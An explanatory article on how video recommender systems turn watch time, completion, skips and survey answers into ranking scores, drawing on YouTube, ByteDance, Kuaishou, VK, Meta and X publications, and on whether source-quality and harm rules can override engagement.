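# Watch time in recommender systems, and whether source-quality and harm rules can override it

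## How a recommendation feed works and what it means to override it

A recommender system is software that selects, for each person, a few items from a collection too large to browse. On a video platform, the selection appears as a feed: the homepage, the column of suggestions beside a playing video, or the stream of short clips that a viewer swipes through. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building YouTube's system, wrote in the company's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system* that recommendations drive more viewing on YouTube than channel subscriptions or search do.

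Early feeds were much the same for everyone. In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos could open the site and find sport and music. Feeds now rely on predictions about each person, and on video platforms many of these are about viewing, such as whether the person will start a video and how long they will watch it. Platforms also say that other considerations, such as whether a source is reliable or a video is harmful, can override those predictions. To judge that claim, one has to know where in the system such considerations could be applied.

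### One request, from billions of videos to about ten

When a viewer opens the app, the app requests a feed. The recommender has to return one quickly and cannot evaluate every video in detail, so it narrows the selection in steps. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a page from a company course, describes three steps: candidate generation, scoring (which most engineers call ranking) and re-ranking.

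Candidate generation takes a description of the viewer and returns a shortlist, which on YouTube is hundreds or thousands of videos out of billions. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how the company did this a decade ago, and The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), gives the steps. Each video has an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near similar videos in an abstract space. The system averages the embeddings of the videos a person has watched, does the same for the words they have searched for, and adds geographic and demographic details. A neural network turns all this into an embedding for the viewer, and the videos nearest to it become the shortlist. Google's engineers trained the network to predict the next video a person would watch, so watching behaviour shapes the feed before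 any video is scored.

The ranking stage gives every candidate on the shortlist a score, using far more information about each pairing of viewer and video. The 2016 system used hundreds of features, the most important of which described how the viewer had interacted with the same video and similar ones before. Its score was an estimate of expected watch time, using a formula explained in the next section. Now the score is more commonly a weighted sum of several predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is the typical design, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a day-long workshop of 18 participants representing seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and it is one of the few places where people who run feeds have publicly compared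 their experience.

Re-ranking applies rules to the ordered list. It removes videos the viewer has explicitly disliked, moves fresher ones up and makes the selection more varied. About ten videos then reach the screen. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes the same division of work, in which the ranking stage optimises engagement and re-ranking brings in business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetisation.

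A small worked case makes the middle stage easier to see. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform that fetches about 100 candidates per request from three pools: creators the viewer follows, the fastest-spreading 1% of videos, and videos that match the viewer's interests. It then computes

score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × quality + w₃ × recency + w₄ × social boost

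and finally removes duplicate creators and inserts advertisements. Take some invented numbers. Let the weights be 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and let two videos be equally recent with no social boost. Video A matches the viewer closely but is poor (similarity 0.9, quality 0.2, recency 0.5) and scores 0.59. Video B matches less well but is good (0.6, 0.9, 0.5) and scores 0.58. A wins. Raise the quality weight from 0.2 to 0.3, leave everything else alone, and B wins by 0.67 to 0.61. Nobody has removed A or written a rule against it.

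A rule that acts at re-ranking can rearrange only the videos that earlier stages let through. In the same simulation, a new video is first shown about 200 to 500 times to a random audience. It enters the general pool only if more than 15% of those showings produce engagement, and the viral pool only if it gets more than 100 interactions an hour. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, but the limit on re-ranking applies to any system built this way. For example, if the shortlist for a question about vaccines contains no videos from a hospital or health agency, re-ranking cannot add one.

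Some newer systems do not fully separate these stages. OneRec, a 2025 design that *Harmonizing Generative Retrieval and Ranking in Chain-of-Recommendation* (2026) cites, uses one generative model for both retrieval and ranking. Because OneRec has no separate shortlist to filter, a quality rule would presumably have to act through the model's training or on its finished output. The three-stage description still fits most of the systems for which there is public evidence about overrides.

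### What a person does, what they value, and what others judge

The terms in a ranking score can measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as a user's action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or seconds watched. An item-level survey asks the user about a specific item, for instance whether it was worth their time. A quality metric is a score for an item that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good and bad direction, such as a rating for informativeness or toxicity. The score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a fixed rule of thumb.

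These measures can disagree about the same video. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that as content approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more on average, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Survey responses can also differ from quality ratings, when viewers love a video that is false.

In practice, a ranking system handles all three in much the same form, as predictions. Few people fill in surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Raters cannot watch everything, so another model extends their judgements to the remaining videos. The resulting numbers look alike in the ranking score, but they differ in whose judgement the model was trained to predict.

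An override is any rule that changes a platform's recommendations based on a criterion other than predicted engagement. It may lower a video's score (a demotion), raise it (a boost) or bar the video from recommendations while leaving it available by search or link (an exclusion). A rule counts as an override whatever its motive. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (October 2026) reported that YouTube would start to prioritise originality in recommending short videos. That would also be an override, though originality has little to do with truth or harm.

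Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company pursues goals. The company as a whole has topline goals, such as daily users or revenue. Teams have goals for six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout, a random group of users who do not get the new features. The company uses experiments of a week or two to decide whether to launch a single change. The terms inside the ranking function are the lowest level. "The platform maximises watch time" can be true at one level and false at another. For example, a formula might contain a large quality term while managers approve only those changes that raise viewing. The quality term would then tend to shrink over many launches, which someone reading the formula on one day would not see.

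### Why YouTube moved from clicks to watch time

YouTube's best-known change to its recommendation criterion replaced one engagement signal, views, with another, watch time. When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team put video views above everything else and had the recommender maximise clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views surged, but people were switching from one video to the next without finishing them.

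Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan clicks on the next suggestion and gets another video of the same kind. The recommender counted each click as a success, and the more misleading a thumbnail was, the more successes it got.

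In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that time watched would become the leading indicator for related and recommended videos, though clicks would still count. A few months later, in a post on why it focuses on watch time, YouTube told creators that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, while the new one favoured videos people watched over those they clicked and abandoned. YouTube extended the change to search in October, after experiments that it summed up as "less clicking, more watching".

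Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow. Cunningham and colleagues add that the company reported higher retention in the long run, meaning that more people kept coming back. The episode shows a platform accepting a large fall in its main metric, but for the sake of another measure of engagement that it expected to serve the business better. In its post to creators, the company wrote openly about competing with the hours that households spend on television. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept a similar fall for the sake of accuracy or safety.

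Watch time also has a flaw. It helped the tennis fan because a person who wants match footage will keep watching it, but a system can also increase watch time by drawing people away from what they came for. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which examines internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits against social media companies, quotes a senior YouTube engineer who wrote that maximising watch time meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had when coming to YouTube". Goodrow publicly conceded something close to this, recalling late nights of random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began to measure satisfaction alongside engagement in 2016. According to its current help page, the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction.

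### The claim that responsibility can overrule engagement

Both of those goals concern the viewer. In the 2021 post, Goodrow listed clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes as important signals, but wrote that they "can be overruled" by what the company believes it owes not only its users but also society. Because the list includes surveys, this applies to what viewers say they value as well as what they do.

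Goodrow gives the example of a person who watches videos claiming that the Earth is flat and reports being very satisfied with them. Engagement is high and the survey answer is five stars, so every signal from the viewer supports recommending more of the same. If the report is sincere, better surveys would not help, because the viewer is not mistaken about their own enjoyment. But the videos are false, and recommending them may affect other people. Identifying these problems requires outside judgement, which is why YouTube says it uses human evaluators and medical experts to train its classifiers.

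An override changes a ranking only where predicted engagement conflicts with quality or harm rules. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found negative correlations between quality scores and predicted engagement, though not everywhere, and these were large enough to count as an important ranking problem. Goodrow argued that borderline content, YouTube's term for videos that come close to breaking its rules, is on average no more engaging than other content, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. That would suggest conflict is rare, but YouTube had been demoting borderline content since 2019, which partly explains the low view counts in 2021. Averages also reveal little about a personalised feed, because the ranking score predicts what each viewer will do, and the satisfied flat-earther will clearly watch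 flat-earth videos.

A more serious objection is that demoting videos leaves the platform to judge what counts as misinformation, in a way viewers can hardly notice. Goodrow granted that there is often no clear consensus on what is misinformation and that the answer can vary with a person's perspective, and gave this as a reason to leave such videos up. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), written under the European Union's Digital Services Act, argues that raising trustworthy content in recommendations is often more proportionate than removal, which can threaten freedom of expression. That is a reasonable argument for demoting videos instead of deleting them, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because the platform still makes the judgement.

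YouTube has held this position since. In its current public statement, *Recommendations*, YouTube says that a channel's reputation and quality help determine how, when and to whom its videos appear, and that it elevates high-quality voices on news, personal finance, medicine and science. Google's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code, again lists raising high-quality information in rankings and recommendations among YouTube's methods.

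### Ranking, exposure and people

"Can be overruled" might mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

A rule can change the ranking, because a large enough penalty will move any video down, as changing one weight did above. But the system may not apply the rule to every video it should, and a video without a label keeps its full score. Goodrow promised that a person watching a video about the COVID-19 vaccine would not see misleading ones beside it, but only "to the extent that our system can detect them".

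A rule can demote videos in one feed and have much less effect on total exposure, meaning what people see across the platform, because viewers also arrive through subscriptions, searches and links from elsewhere. YouTube's often-cited 70% fall in watch time on borderline videos covers only recommendations in the United States from channels to which the viewer had not subscribed. Google argues for measuring exposure because two videos may both be removed within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million, yet add equally to a count of removals. Its own measure, the violative view rate, estimates the share of all views that go to rule-breaking videos, currently about 0.1%. Borderline videos by definition stay within the rules, so that rate could hold steady while viewing of them doubled.

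Results are most limited on whether the rule changes what people feel, believe or do. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes often affect what users report experiencing on a platform, such as bullying or nudity. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation typically stay below 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) after one to six months. They caution that this doesn't prove feeds have no such effects, partly because experiments on individual users miss how publishers adapt to a ranking. Chapman and Steinberg note that the EU risk assessment for YouTube lists recommender safeguards for minors without demonstrating that they work. By 2019 the company's strategy documents already contained survey figures on how many young users regretted their time on YouTube or had lost sleep to it, so it had the means to investigate.

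## How watch time, completion and click-away become a ranking score

A ranking score is built from predictions that a model learns from a log of how many seconds people watched earlier videos, whether they finished, and whether they left at once. Engineers decide how to turn that log into targets for the model to predict, and how much each prediction counts toward the score. Any quality or harm rule has to override the resulting score to change a video's rank.

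### The 2016 method: watch time from clicks

The YouTube ranker that Covington, Adams and Sargin described in 2016 estimated watch time with logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The method estimates the probability p of an event, here a click, by setting the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) equal to a weighted sum of the available facts about the viewer and the video.

Normally, every impression (one showing of one video to one person) counts once in training. YouTube's engineers instead counted each clicked impression in proportion to its watch time and each unclicked one as 1, according to the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*.

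Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for four minutes each. Weighting each click by minutes watched gives the clicks a total weight of 50 × 4 = 200, while the 950 ignored impressions count as 1 each. The model learns odds of 200/950, or about 0.21. The true average watch time is 200/1,000, or 0.20 minutes per impression. Because the odds are close to the expected watch time per impression, the ranker can use them directly as the score.

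The general version shows when this works. With N impressions, k clicks and watch times T₁ to Tₖ,

odds = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k) = average watch time per impression / (1 − click rate)

At a click rate of 5%, the odds overstate watch time by about 5%, which hardly matters, but the error grows with the click rate. A second video with an enticing thumbnail might get clicks from 500 of 1,000 people, who each stay for only 24 seconds. The total is again 200 minutes and the true average is again 0.20, but the odds are 200/500 = 0.40. The formula would score this video almost twice as high as the four-minute video, although YouTube had tried to hold back such videos when it moved from clicks to watch time. The approximation is safe on a page of thumbnails because each viewer ignores most of them.

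The method fails completely in a feed that people swipe through. Every video starts playing automatically, so in effect everyone has "clicked", k equals N, and the formula divides by zero. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* that engineers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social app, could not apply the method directly for this reason. The Russian network VK ran into the same problem.

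Services where people still choose from thumbnails can keep using clicks and look for a better way to model watch time. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, write that ranking by predicted click remains common practice but doesn't capture what a video service wants. Working at the streaming company Tubi, they use Tweedie regression because it suits data like watch time per impression, which is often exactly zero and otherwise positive with a long tail. They say openly that they want longer watch time because it brings in more revenue.

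### Thirty seconds of one video, ten of another

Watch time and completion rate (here, the share of a video's length that a person watched) can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two videos the person liked more. If someone watches 30 seconds of a minute-long video and then all of a ten-second clip, the longer video scores three times as high on watch time, but the clip scores twice as high on completion rate.

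Long videos collect more seconds of watch time whether or not anyone likes them, an effect engineers call duration bias. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* that a model trained on raw seconds therefore recommends too many long videos. Completion rate favors short videos because they are easier to finish. In *Search & discovery tips*, a help page for creators, YouTube lists both average view duration and average percentage viewed among the signals that inform ranking, but doesn't give their weights.

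Completion also doesn't measure how much longer someone would have watched. Zhao (2024) gives the example of two people who finish the same 30-second video, one who had seen enough and one who would have kept watching if there had been more. The log records 30 seconds for both. Zhao proposes estimating a counterfactual watch time, which is how long each person would have watched if the video had not ended. The Xiaohongshu engineers object that this leaves out replays, when people do keep watching.

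Another remedy is to compare watches of videos of similar length. In 2022, Zhan and colleagues proposed sorting the training data by video length into groups of equal size and fitting a separate regression for each group, a method that *SWaT* (2024) summarises. The model then learns where a watch ranks within its group, so it compares thirty seconds of a minute-long video with other watches of videos about a minute long. But if one group ends at 30 seconds, the model may score a 29-second clip and a 31-second clip by quite different standards. Zhao and colleagues criticise the method for these jumps and for missing finer patterns within a group.

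Liu, Han and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, go further and compare each watch with the rest of that video's own audience. Write S(u, i) for the time that user u spent on video i. The label is

Q(u, i) = Pr( S(u′, i) ≤ S(u, i) | i )

where u′ stands for any viewer of the same video. In words, the label is the share of the video's audience who watched for no longer than this person did. It always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the video.

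The labels for the two watches above depend on how other people behaved, so the audience figures here are invented. Suppose 85% of those who start the minute-long video have left by the 30-second mark. The 30-second watch then gets a label of 0.85. Suppose also that the ten-second clip loops, and 40% of its viewers keep watching past the end. A single full viewing then gets only 0.60. On these figures the half-watched video is the better sign of interest, but a different audience could reverse the order. The labels also depend on how the app records watch time. If it stops counting when the video ends, everyone who finishes gets a label of 1, which brings back the ceiling that Zhao described.

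ByteDance's researchers add a version that compares a watch with the same person's other watches, within a band of similar video lengths. This matters because some people swipe away nearly everything and others sit patiently through whatever appears. To merge the two labels, they convert each to a z-score (its position on a standard bell curve), combine these as

z = (α·z_user + β·z_video) / √(α² + β²)

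and convert the result back to a number between 0 and 1. With equal weights, labels of 0.85 and 0.60 merge into 0.82. All of this needs history. In the public data they used, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, a tenth of users and videos had no more than ten records, which is too few to say much about what is normal for them.

After this correction, the labels for every video average exactly one half if the distribution is continuous. A clip that nearly everyone watches to the end therefore has the same average label as one that most people abandon. The researchers want this because they regard a video's length and popularity as distortions of the viewer's true preference. But viewers may have had a good reason to abandon the clip, and that information is lost. Whether to treat such a difference as bias depends partly on what the feed is meant to do.

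The tests do not settle whether the corrected label is closer to what people like. One measure, XAUC, is the share of pairs of watches that a model correctly orders by actual seconds watched. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the Kuaishou data, a model trained on completion rate scored 0.57, one trained on raw seconds about 0.68, and one trained on the merged label 0.72. This is good evidence that the correction helps to predict seconds watched, but it has little bearing on liking. A live test against the production model also measured engagement. The merged version raised watch time by 0.32% and finished videos by 1.1%, cut skips by 0.9%, and raised the number of days on which people used the app by 0.03%.

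Comparisons of this kind also depend heavily on the implementation. In the ByteDance tests, the 2016 YouTube method scored between 0.38 and 0.46, which is worse than chance. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on a different portion of the same Kuaishou release and got 0.71. The method was built on clicks, so testing it on data from a feed that users swipe through requires a substitute for clicks, and the choice of substitute may well explain much of the gap.

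### Skips, completions and replays

Two videos can have the same average watch time, even after perfect correction, but different viewing patterns. For example, half the viewers of one 30-second video might leave after about two seconds while the other half watch to the end, for an average of 16 seconds. Nearly everyone who sees another 30-second video might leave at around 16 seconds. A ranker that uses only the average cannot distinguish them, but a platform worried about skips would prefer the second and one that wants completions would prefer the first.

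Zhao and colleagues looked at the full spread of watch times on Xiaohongshu and found that videos have recognisable shapes. A cooking video had two peaks, one for people who left early and one for those who watched it all. A beauty video had a third, from replays. A film compilation had several, because viewers tended to leave when the scene changed. The researchers model the chance of each watch time t as a mixture:

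p(t) = ω₀·λe^(−λt) + ω₁·N(t; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + ω_K·N(t; μ_K, σ_K²)

The term with λ represents people who swipe away at once. It is an exponential curve, highest at zero and falling quickly. Each N is a bell curve centred on a typical stopping point μ, such as a scene change or the end of the video. The ω terms are shares that add up to 1. A neural network sets all these values for each pairing of viewer and video. The expected watch time is ω₀/λ + ω₁μ₁ + … + ω_Kμ_K. For the video that splits its audience, this is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 seconds, and the ranker now has the split as well as the average.

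VK's engineers had trouble reproducing this. In *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) report that on 282 million interactions from a production platform, the mixture ordered watches by length less accurately than a plain regression on seconds (0.659 against 0.707). Some of its bell curves had narrowed around individual training examples, so the model was memorising. Their version, which first estimates the probability of a skip and then models how long people watch if they stay, scored 0.719. Engineers can also use its predicted curve to calculate the chance that someone stays past three seconds, or past 90% of the length, without training another model.

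The live test at VK is one of the more informative in this literature because it lasted six weeks and reports more than watch time. VK ran the new model on 5% of its traffic and compared it with the old model on another 5%. Skips, which VK defines as leaving within three seconds, fell by 6.2%, and people went through 31.2 videos per session, compared with 28.5. Dislikes fell by 8.3% and shares rose by 14.6%, but total viewing time was flat (−0.03%) and likes barely moved (+0.1%). The engineers take this to mean that people skipped less without being drawn into watching for longer. That seems right, and the drop in dislikes supports it. But because likes stayed flat, the fall in skips may not mean that people enjoyed the videos more.

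*Beyond a Scalar* turns the same idea into four outcomes. Watching less than 30% of a video is an early exit, 30% to 90% is a middle exit, 90% to 110% is a completion, and anything above that is "overplay". The researchers fixed these boundaries in advance and do not claim they are natural. A creator whose viewers usually leave at 88% would do better if the completion threshold were slightly lower.

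Prediction error also favours some videos. In *DADF*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a predictor at Kuaishou that was accurate on average. When they grouped its predictions by what viewers then did, the predictions were too high for short watches and too low for long ones. Some of this error is unavoidable because nobody can foresee every skip, but part of it was predictable. They argue that such errors can give too much exposure to videos people will skip and too little to videos they would have watched at length.

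Correcting the predictable part raised average time per device by 0.65%, 0.24% and 0.20% in three live tests, and Kuaishou extended all three changes to its full traffic. A company that adopts a change for a 0.20% gain will notice a quality rule that reduces time per device by 1%.

### Combining the predictions

By now the system has a whole set of predictions for each video. In the usual weighted sum, they combine like this:

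score = w₁·P(finish) + w₂·E(seconds watched) + w₃·P(like) + … − w₄·P(skip) − w₅·P("not interested")

P stands for a predicted probability and E for an expected amount. The terms with minus signs represent click-away, so a video that the viewer will probably swipe past loses points before it is shown. The weights also have to convert between units, because a probability never exceeds 1 while a watch can last for thousands of seconds, so even a tiny weight on watch time may account for most of the score.

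By 2019, YouTube had moved to ranking videos with many predictions. That year, Zhao and colleagues at Google published a ranker that sorts its objectives into two groups, according to a passage quoted in Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper*. Engagement objectives include clicks and the degree of engagement with a video, while satisfaction objectives include likes and ratings. A single network predicts them all using a mixture of experts, in which several smaller networks specialise and the model learns how much each objective should draw on each of them. This helps because the objectives can conflict, and a network that shared everything between them would predict each one less accurately.

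A recommender that makes several predictions about a video still has to weigh them against each other. In *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), Google researchers describe most earlier work as tuning the settings of a hand-made formula. Their system, which YouTube has deployed, learns how to combine the predictions instead. It takes short-term predictions as input and picks a whole set of videos to maximise long-term satisfaction, while a separate procedure keeps the balance between objectives stable. If the combination is learned, the influence of one prediction can depend on the values of the others, so there may be no short table of weights for YouTube to publish and no single answer to how much watch time counts.

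Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, has said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He described the goal as long-term value to the user, which the company measures by whether people come back and feel that YouTube delivered. PPC Land reported these remarks in 2026 in *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. Return visits are also a measure of behaviour, though they take longer to observe than seconds watched.

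Some platforms multiply where others add. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking*, set out the formula behind the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. In simplified form it is

score = (w₁·watch time + w₂·later viewing + w₃·creator time) × completion × interaction × position-adjusted later viewing

Whether the platform multiplies by completion or adds it can change the ranking. In an example with invented values that leaves out the last two factors, one video has time terms that sum to 40 and a completion score of 0.1, and another has 20 and 0.5. If the platform multiplies, they score 4 and 10, so the video that people are more likely to finish ranks higher. If it adds completion with a weight of 10, they score 41 and 25, so the video with more watch time ranks higher. In a multiplied score, one very low factor can cancel any amount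 of watch time.

Taobao's time terms also reach beyond the video itself. "Later viewing" is the time a person goes on to spend on the videos that follow. The system credits a video only with later ones to which it has some link, such as a nearby position in the feed, the same creator or the same category. "Creator time" is what the person spends on that creator over seven days, with recent days counting for more. The position adjustment is there because people who are still swiping deep into a session tend to be heavy users, so whatever appears there would otherwise look good. Chen and colleagues tested the three additions in the live app:

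| Prediction added to the score | Videos viewed | Watch time | Three-day return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-adjusted later viewing | +2.49% | −0.04% | +0.02% |
| Later viewing, linked videos only | −1.92% | +1.23% | +0.11% |
| Creator time over seven days | −0.50% | +0.35% | +0.21% |

Each addition affects the feed differently. Crediting linked later viewing led to fewer videos and more minutes of viewing, while the position-adjusted version had nearly the opposite effect. The creator term brought the largest gain in return visits and a 4% increase in views of creators whom Taobao classes as high quality. That increase came from an engagement term that happened to favour those creators, not from a rule about quality. The paper describes the formula's structure and effects but omits the values of the weights.

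### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed its actual weights more fully than any other platform. It mainly carries text posts but ranks video in the same feed. Twitter first released a formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback and welcomed it because people could improve their feeds by rejecting posts. The company had already changed the published file once before the institute wrote about it.

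The current releases go much further. In May 2026, xAI's *x algorithm* added a pre-trained model and a program that runs retrieval and ranking from end to end. In July, Elon Musk promised to open the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August, X added its working weights and the code that filters posts. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) considered this release far more substantial than the earlier ones and reported that copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as liking it.

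*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a larger version of the weighted sum above, in which about sixty predictions for each post are multiplied by weights and added up. They include the chance that the person will reply, follow the author, watch the video, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds they will look at it. The guide *X just open sourced its algorithm*, which covers the May code, adds that a video view counts only if the video is long enough, which stops a two-second clip from easily collecting completed views.

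X keeps changing the weights in its ranking score. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. The ranker multiplies this weight by the predicted probability of a "not interested", so it lowers a post's score before anyone presses the button. A 1% chance takes off 0.56 points. A like now has a weight of 0.708, so this loss cancels the points from a 79% chance of a like.

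In a weighted sum, only the ratios between weights affect the order, so a single weight quoted alone can mislead. The penalty for a "not interested" has risen steadily, but the weight on a like has also risen, from 0.5 in August. The penalty was about 86 times the weight of a like in August and is about 79 times now, so it has fallen slightly in relative terms.

The December release also shows how a platform can switch off part of an engagement score. X labels posts that appear to fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a labelled post. Mick could not confirm that this is live, because the last switch in the chain is missing from the public code. He thinks it probably is, since X already looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed.

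An outsider could not reproduce anyone's feed from the weights alone. The weights multiply predictions that depend on what X has recorded about each user, and a post's score can change from one day to the next because the model has changed, even though the weights have not. Meta similarly says in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated June 2026) that its system uses several models together and that their input signals change frequently. Still, outsiders can use X's release to work out how large a penalty would have to be to outweigh a given prediction, which nobody outside YouTube can do for YouTube.

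### What watching does not reveal about the viewer

Much of the work on watch time describes its aim as recovering genuine interest from noisy behaviour. Liu, Han and colleagues write this as an equation, in which watch time is the sum of three parts:

S = C + P + ε

C covers confounders such as video length or user habits, ε is random noise, and P is genuine preference. The researchers call whatever systematic variation remains after the corrections "preference", but nothing measures P directly.

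A person may keep watching footage of a disaster because it frightens them. If they stay longer than most viewers, and longer than they usually stay on videos of that length, both of ByteDance's labels come out high. They may well finish the video and send it to someone. The adjustments for length, popularity and patience don't correct for this, because the distress is specific to that person and that video, as a preference would be. A negative weight helps only if the system expects them to press "not interested", and people in that state may press nothing.

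Habit is a partial exception. Comparing someone's watch time with their own past watches corrects for a routine of watching everything for a long time. But a habit tied to one kind of video, such as checking for news of the same conflict every night, still appears in the data as a strong and stable taste.

Inattention can even look like enthusiasm. If a phone left on a kitchen counter finishes a short video and plays it again, *Beyond a Scalar* would classify this as overplay, the strongest of its four outcomes. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish a deliberate replay from automatic looping or a logging error. The problem is worst in swiped feeds, where videos start and continue without any decision from the viewer.

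The same paper reports a rough test of how watching relates to more deliberate reactions. The test used the output of a model trained only on watch times to help predict whether a person would like, comment on or forward a video, or follow its creator. Adding that output to basic facts about the viewer and the video raised the accuracy from about 0.67 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Watching patterns therefore carry some information about what people choose to endorse, but in this test they added only a little to what the system could already predict. Beaupré acknowledges the same difficulty in saying that YouTube does not want "to just assume that all time is valuable". A platform needs other evidence, such as viewers' own answers, to find out which time was valuable.

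## How surveys and user controls correct watch time

YouTube asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. If three people each watch for ten minutes and give five, four and three stars, the video has 30 minutes of watch time but 20 of valued watchtime. In an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, Beaupré described the aim as learning how viewers "feel about the time they're spending".

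YouTube tests the model that predicts everyone else's ratings by comparing its predictions with real ratings kept out of the training. This is a sensible test, but those ratings come only from people who answer surveys, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about people who dismiss every survey.

YouTube has not published how the prediction enters the ranking score. One natural method would be to multiply expected watch time by the chance of a four- or five-star rating. A video with 10 expected minutes and a 30% chance would then count for 3 minutes, and one with 6 expected minutes and an 80% chance would count for 4.8.

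### How well a model can predict the answers

At the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. One of them reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers (0.2 squared). If ratings followed a bell curve, the 10% of videos with the highest predicted ratings would have actual ratings averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

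That is weak evidence about any one video, though a small average gain can still matter over billions of recommendations. Several platforms also found that the same model was more accurate for some kinds of content than for others.

Survey answers depend on the wording of the question. Participants found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which matters for a measure that counts every 4 and 5 as a success. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

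Meta has since published more detail than YouTube. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta's older rules of thumb for identifying real interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches. A small model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%. Its inputs include the main ranker's existing predictions, so it works partly by learning which kinds of engagement go with good survey answers.

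Facebook now gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. It also uses the predictions in candidate generation, where they can bring in videos that a later adjustment could not. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are unsurprising, because Meta trained the model on much the same question. The rise in engagement suggests that showing people videos they would rate highly mostly served the company's usual goals too.

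*Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, tested whether answers to three survey questions helped predict if a person would come back the next day. The team had roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question. Without survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers about interest or about whether the video was worth the viewer's time made no significant difference. Adding answers to "How likely or unlikely are you to return" for more posts like this one raised accuracy to 83%.

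The team then predicted the answer to that question for every viewer and video and adjusted the ranking score. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer,

- above p = 0.76, the video gains a fixed amount α
- below p = 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p)
- in between, its score does not change

The team chose the lower threshold so that about 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer, accepting that about 40% of these demotions would be mistakes. Over 14 days, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and content reports by 1.4%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

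### Who answers, and about which videos

A survey misleads if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *USM*, by Yu, Wen and colleagues at TikTok (2024), corrects for this by training a second model to predict the probability that a user will answer, then weighting each answer by one divided by that probability. Suppose keen users answer 10% of the surveys they see and reluctant users answer 2%. Each answer from a keen user then counts 10 times, and each answer from a reluctant user counts 50 times. The method assumes that reluctant users who answer resemble those who don't, and it can't correct for people who never answer.

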